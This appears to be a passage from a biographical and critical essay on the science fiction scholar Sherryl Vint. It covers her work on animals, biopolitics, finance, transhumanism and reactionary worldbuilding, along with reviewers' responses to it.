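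When she accepted the lifetime award, Vint thanked the field for giving her "an academic home". She thought the generosity of its scholars was a large part of why their research was relevant to the world outside. She thanked her PhD supervisor and her external examiner, and gave Bould special credit for shaping her scholarship. She called her colleagues at *Science Fiction Studies*, including Gordon and Evans, "a second family".

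Much of the rest was about politics. Vint said she had tried to show in her research that science fiction is an important place for political argument. She was writing in the first year of the pandemic, when measures such as debt relief had suddenly become possible, and she did not yet know whether governments would extend them or return to austerity and make racial inequality worse. She recalled a 2014 speech in which Ursula K. Le Guin spoke of writers who can "see alternatives to how we live now". For Vint, this meant recognizing that arrangements people describe as inescapable could be different.

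## Later books and public arguments

Vint argued in *Bodies of Tomorrow* that a person is always a body and never only a mind. Other animals have bodies too, and her second book, *Animal Alterity: Science Fiction and the Question of the Animal* (2010; "alterity" means otherness), is about the line people draw between themselves and other species.

### Humans and other animals

Vint had prepared for the book by editing a special issue of *Science Fiction Studies* on animals in July 2008 and co-editing *Humanimalia*, a journal about relations between humans and animals that began in September 2009. According to Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (2010), the book debuted at a symposium in Riverside's library on 27 May 2010, two years before she took a job at the university.

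In Vint's account, people have defined the human by excluding animals, although *Homo sapiens* shares a biological origin with them. Accepting this kinship would change how people treat other species and how they see themselves, since it would remind them of their own bodies. She values science fiction because its writers so often have to imagine a mind unlike ours. She also suggests that one reason the genre has so many aliens is that they have no history with us, while an animal that could speak might have much to say about how we have treated it. In invasion stories from *The War of the Worlds* onwards, a stronger species treats humans much as humans treat animals.

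Her best short example is Paolo Bacigalupi's story "The People of Sand and Slag", which she described to Eschrich when he asked how she teaches the subject. In the story, pollution and climate change have ruined the planet, and people have found it easier to alter their own biology than to repair the damage. They can breathe sulfur and surf on an oil-slicked ocean. They believe all other species are extinct until they find a living dog. It charms them for a while, but they don't know how to look after it, and when they get bored with its fragility, they eat it.

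Vint's students at first admire the characters' ability to breathe sulfur, but she finds that the students are frightened by how little these characters feel. She uses the story to show that people who refuse to see themselves as animals develop a certain coldness, and that how they treat other species helps make them the kind of humans they are. The reading extends her earlier case against people who dream of leaving the body behind. It also depends on the animal being a dog, which most readers pity without a critic's help, and an animal such as a crab would have tested it harder.

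Vint also makes a practical argument. She told Eschrich that agribusiness turns animals and plants into machines for profit, and that even someone who cares nothing for them should worry, because intensive farming endangers human survival. This argument may persuade more people than an appeal to kinship, but it gives no reason to object to a cruel farm that doesn't harm the environment.

In *And say the animal responded... in Klingon?*, McHugh (2011) called *Animal Alterity* the first book-length study of what science fiction can contribute to thinking about animals. She admired its range, from H. G. Wells to obscure magazine stories, and noted that Vint avoids the defensive tone of critics who feel they must justify the genre. Vint discusses only novels and short stories, which leaves open McHugh's question about what happens when these stories move to film, television and comics. McHugh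 did not count this as a fault, but the gap is curious because Vint was then editing a journal of science fiction film and television. The review appeared in *Humanimalia*, Vint's other journal.

Boothby (2025) gave a later and more independent judgment in *Animals and Science Fiction*, a review for the Nordic journal *Fafnir* of an essay collection. Boothby called Vint's *Animal Alterity* "seminal" but found that scholars had done limited work on the subject since. The collection includes Castle and Champion (2024), *From Animal Alterity to Animal Studies and SF Today*, a conversation with Vint about the book and what came after it. Scholars in the field evidently still start from *Animal Alterity*, though fewer have built on it than McHugh hoped.

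### Life as a commodity

At the 2010 symposium, Vint gave a paper on Joan Slonczewski's novel *A Door into Ocean* that connected her work on animals to biopolitics, the subject of her next major study. Michel Foucault used the term for a modern state's power to make people live and let them die, which he contrasted with a king's power to put his subjects to death or let them live. Vint argued that animals and humans are both bodies subject to this power. She concluded from Slonczewski's imagined community, which includes non-human members, that nobody has to choose between animal and human welfare.

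Four years later she told Eschrich, more plainly, that biopolitics describes how biological life becomes an object of government. In Foucault's history, rulers from the late eighteenth century began to think less about individuals and families and more about the population as a whole, whose birth rate, death rate and unemployment they could measure and adjust. Vint herself is interested in which lives a society fosters and which it neglects. She asks which communities live near nuclear waste, and whether companies distribute medicines according to patients' needs or their own profits.

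Vint's classroom example was the film *World War Z*, in which zombies overrun the world's cities. The film first separates humans, whose lives matter, from zombies, whose lives do not. Anyone who becomes a zombie is part of a horde, and nobody cares what happens to it. The film also ranks the living. The government airlifts Brad Pitt's character from a massacre to a ship because it wants his skills, and he and his family can stay only while he is useful. Officials leave other people unprotected but do not kill them. Vint then asked her students to compare this with the treatment of poor people, or of people with HIV/AIDS in recent history.

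*World War Z* explains the sorting of lives very well, but Vint's account of it includes no buying or selling of life, which became her main subject. In *Biopolitical Futures in Twenty-First-Century Speculative Fiction*, Vint (2021) argues that biotechnology companies now reshape biological processes themselves to serve economic ends. Her examples include cloning, synthetic biology, surrogate pregnancy and organ transplants. Borrowing a term from Marx, she calls the result the "real subsumption" of life by capital. Marx distinguished employers who merely take over an existing craft from those who reorganize the work itself for profit. Vint thinks living matter is now being reorganized in this way, under a regime she calls "epivitality".

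The television series *Orphan Black*, which is about clones, illustrates this better than the zombies do. Its writers use the old worry about whether a copy can have an identity of its own, but Vint told Eschrich that they were also deeply engaged with patent law, personalized stem cell lines and a company's control over someone's biology.

Vint argues that human rights cannot fix these relations, and she ends the book with a posthumanist account of why life has value that does not start from what it can earn. Her claim about rights is the most contestable part. A right against coercion would not help a woman who agreed to every term of a paid pregnancy and still made a bad bargain. But rights can also cover pay and working conditions, and most countries already ban the sale of organs. A defender of human rights could answer that the problem is how few of them governments enforce.

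Reviewers praised the book. Hugh C. O'Connell called it "rich and compelling", though he was writing in *Science Fiction Studies*, which Vint helped to edit. Sharon Tran, who had no such connection, praised its "truly impressive range" of fiction in her review for *American Literary History*.

### Business plans and finance

While studying the sale of biological materials, Vint read the documents that new biotechnology companies write to attract venture capital. She told the Center for Ideas and Society that she came to regard these documents as a kind of speculative fiction.

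She had explained the idea to Eschrich in 2014. A company's founder writes a story about the value its intellectual property will produce, though there may be nothing concrete to show yet. If investors find the story compelling, they pay, and the imagined value becomes actual money on the stock market and elsewhere. The price may then depend more on the quality of the story than on the quality of the product. Her examples were Snapchat and WhatsApp, whose future profits were then "almost entirely conceptual".

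This is a good description of how a pitch works, and it explains why a literary critic might have something useful to say about one. But the comparison is limited because a founder, unlike a novelist, makes promises and can go to prison for inventing sales figures. Investors also have good reason to judge a business plan by whether its predictions come true, a standard Vint refuses to apply to novels.

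By 2021 her research had moved from start-ups to finance in general, including high-frequency trading, where algorithms buy and sell faster than any person could, and blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. An invitation to write a chapter on the future of money for a book on the sociology of money had encouraged her to think of money as a social technology. People make utopian promises about blockchain in particular, and she wanted to study how novelists who took those promises seriously imagined societies built on them, both good and bad.

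Vint also sees a similarity in how science fiction and finance treat time. A debt is a claim on money that someone has yet to earn. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled such claims into securities called collateralized debt obligations and sold them, so investors were trading in other people's future earnings. The last part of the project was to cover stories set after capitalism and how their authors expect social, racial and environmental justice to come about.

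Her essay on Philip K. Dick's novel *Ubik*, for Political Theology Network, applies the economic argument to one book. The novel's hero, Joe Chip, has an apartment door that demands a coin before it will open. Goods around him start reverting to older versions, and he cannot tell whether he or his employer is dead and in cold storage. Vint reads the novel as being about what happens to people when society treats them as "human capital", a stock of skills to invest in. Joe's alienation begins comically, with his quarrel with the door, and ends with reality dissolving around him.

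### Introductions, surveys and the question of prediction

Vint has written three general books on science fiction. The first was *The Routledge Concise History of Science Fiction* (2011), with Mark Bould. *Science Fiction: A Guide for the Perplexed* followed in 2014, according to SF Encyclopedia. The third, *Science Fiction* (2021), is a pocket-sized volume in MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series. Some biographies date it to 2020, but a bookseller's listing gives 16 February 2021.

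In the MIT Press book, Vint spends little time on definitions. She looks for what they all share and finds "a vision of the world made otherwise", along with the possibilities that might follow from the difference. This is broad enough to include a good deal of fantasy, but Vint is more interested in what people do with science fiction than in policing its border. Baker (2023), in *Review of Science Fiction*, reports that she treats it as an everyday language that scientists, entrepreneurs and campaigners, as well as novelists, use to think about technological change. She also traces how magazine editors helped make "hard" science fiction, the kind that keeps closest to known science, the standard for everything else.

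On this view, prediction is a poor test of science fiction. Vint had told Eschrich that the writers' questions about families and identity matter more than their technical guesses. A forecast also assumes that a particular future is already on its way, and she thinks the best science fiction weakens that assumption. In *California in Science Fiction* (Grossman, Singh and colleagues, 2013), a discussion for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, she gave the example of Karen Tei Yamashita's novel *Tropic of Orange*. A magical orange causes a traffic jam in Los Angeles, and the stranded people turn the highway into a community. The builders of the city's real highways had destroyed neighborhoods to make room for them, so Yamashita reverses this history.

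Vint thinks fiction affects what scientists and companies do. She argues that it helps to direct technological trends as well as reflecting them, though she rejects as a "simple fantasy" the idea that it inspired particular inventions. She made a more modest claim to Eschrich, that researchers have to imagine a changed world before they can work towards one. Her strongest case in the MIT Press book is *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, which opens with an invented American town where the chemicals have killed everything. Randall (2021) recounts in *The story of science fiction and society* how Carson's book revived the environmental movement and helped bring about the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the rest of the book is science and history, so there is no way to tell how much of its effect came from the opening fable.

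Both reviewers recommended the book but disagreed about its gaps. Randall, writing for the magazine *Physics World*, wanted more on gender, race, sexuality and class, which he thought an introduction should cover in separate chapters. Baker, a doctoral student in English, thought the discussion of racism and sexism was excellent but found the chapters on climate and finance rushed. Baker also pointed out that Vint calls Kim Stanley Robinson the most important living science fiction writer on environmental themes but never mentions his socialism. The table of contents partly supports Randall's criticism, since it lists a chapter on "The Colonial Imagination" but none on gender. The omission of Robinson's socialism is more surprising because Vint is so political a critic elsewhere, but Baker found the restraint understandable in a book for such a mixed audience.

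In a later talk, *Humanism as Prosthetic*, Vint discusses two novels about environmental collapse, Matt Bell's *Appleseed* and Maja Lunde's *The History of Bees*. Both add science fiction sections to a realist story. Vint argues that they have to, because climate change outlasts any character's life and realist fiction can't easily portray it. The added sections push readers to think about the species instead of one protagonist. Her framework comes from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that humans are shaped by stories as well as biology, and that the modern world has mistaken one kind of human being for all of humanity. Vint concedes that neither novelist fully supplies the new story Wynter calls for.

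Her edited volumes have probably reached more students than her monographs. The largest is *The Routledge Companion to Science Fiction* (2009), edited with Bould, Andrew M. Butler and Adam Roberts. She, Bould and Butler expanded it as *The New Routledge Companion* in 2024. She also edited *After the Human*, a survey of posthumanist thought, and, with Sümeyra Buran, *Technologies of Feminist Speculative Fiction* (2022, according to Apple Books), on gender, artificial life and the politics of reproduction. Apple Books also lists a Cambridge companion to American utopian literature under 2024.

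### Artificial intelligence and transhumanism

The MIT Press book has one chapter on artificial intelligence, "Robots, AI, and Transhumanism", which takes up 22 of its 224 pages. In it, Vint focuses on the anxieties about AI in current science fiction. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

Vint wrote about transhumanism in *Science Fiction*, a May 2015 essay for Critical Posthumanism's online glossary. She wrote that science fiction inspired the movement, and that the Extropians used to put many science fiction novels on their reading lists. In her account, transhumanists stopped referring to these origins as the technology began to look achievable, though their descriptions of future machines still often read like science fiction. She named the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford that has since closed, and Singularity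 University in California among the organizations that "operate in recognizably SF modes". She also credited the novelist Vernor Vinge's essay on the coming "technological singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, with inspiring both a subgenre and a subculture.

Vint does not quite mean this as an insult, since she thinks science fiction is a serious way to reason about technology. She argues that most fantasies of merging with machines are not posthuman enough, because they keep the old picture of the independent individual and give him more power. She had made a similar criticism of Hans Moravec in *Bodies of Tomorrow*. She preferred novels such as Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, which makes readers doubt the categories they use to recognize a mind. An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, so Vint's history leaves open whether the machines Vinge described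 are possible.

She has said less about automation. In 2021 she recommended *FutureStates*, a series of short films she uses in teaching, and listed job losses to automation among its themes, along with climate change and surveillance by social media. She also chaired the committee for *Asiandroid* (Fernandez, 2023), a dissertation on androids, robots and stereotypes of Asia in science fiction, but its arguments are Fernandez's. Vint appears to have made few other direct comments on AI, and these concern its place in culture, not its safety or regulation.

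### Television, democracy and the political right

Vint's recent collaborations are more openly about politics. She wrote *Programming the Future: Speculative Television and the End of Democracy* (2022) with Jonathan Alexander, who teaches English and informatics at the University of California, Irvine, and had helped to lead the 2013 discussion of California. Vint had earlier argued that the series *ReGenesis* prepared its viewers to accept government security measures, which shows why television matters to a study of politics.

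That example complicates the hope that imagining another world makes people freer. Vint addressed this problem in *Reactionary Worldbuilding* (MIT Press, May 2026), which she edited with Anindita Banerjee, David Higgins and Jordan Carroll. Worldbuilding means inventing a setting that differs from the real one in its history, laws or nature. Critics have usually linked it with progressive politics, because a writer who can picture a fairer society shows that the present one is not inevitable. The book examines how reactionaries use the same skill in conspiracy theories, alternative histories and reenactments of the apocalypse.

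According to the reviewer Chandra Clarke, the central premise is that the techniques of science fiction and fantasy can serve as a form of right-wing political action, as well as a way to write reactionary novels. A conspiracy theory fits this description well because its author supplies hidden rulers, a secret history and rules for reading the evidence, and believers then act in the real world as if they lived in the invented one.

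Vint had already written in her 2015 essay that science fiction expresses visions from the radical left to the ultra-conservative right. But when she accepted her lifetime award in 2020, she spoke of imagined alternatives mainly as a source of hope. The 2026 book's editors still hope that studying reactionary worlds will open up new ways to think about justice and belonging. But they have made it harder to base that hope on imagination alone, since readers can learn from fiction that society could be different without learning which differences to want.
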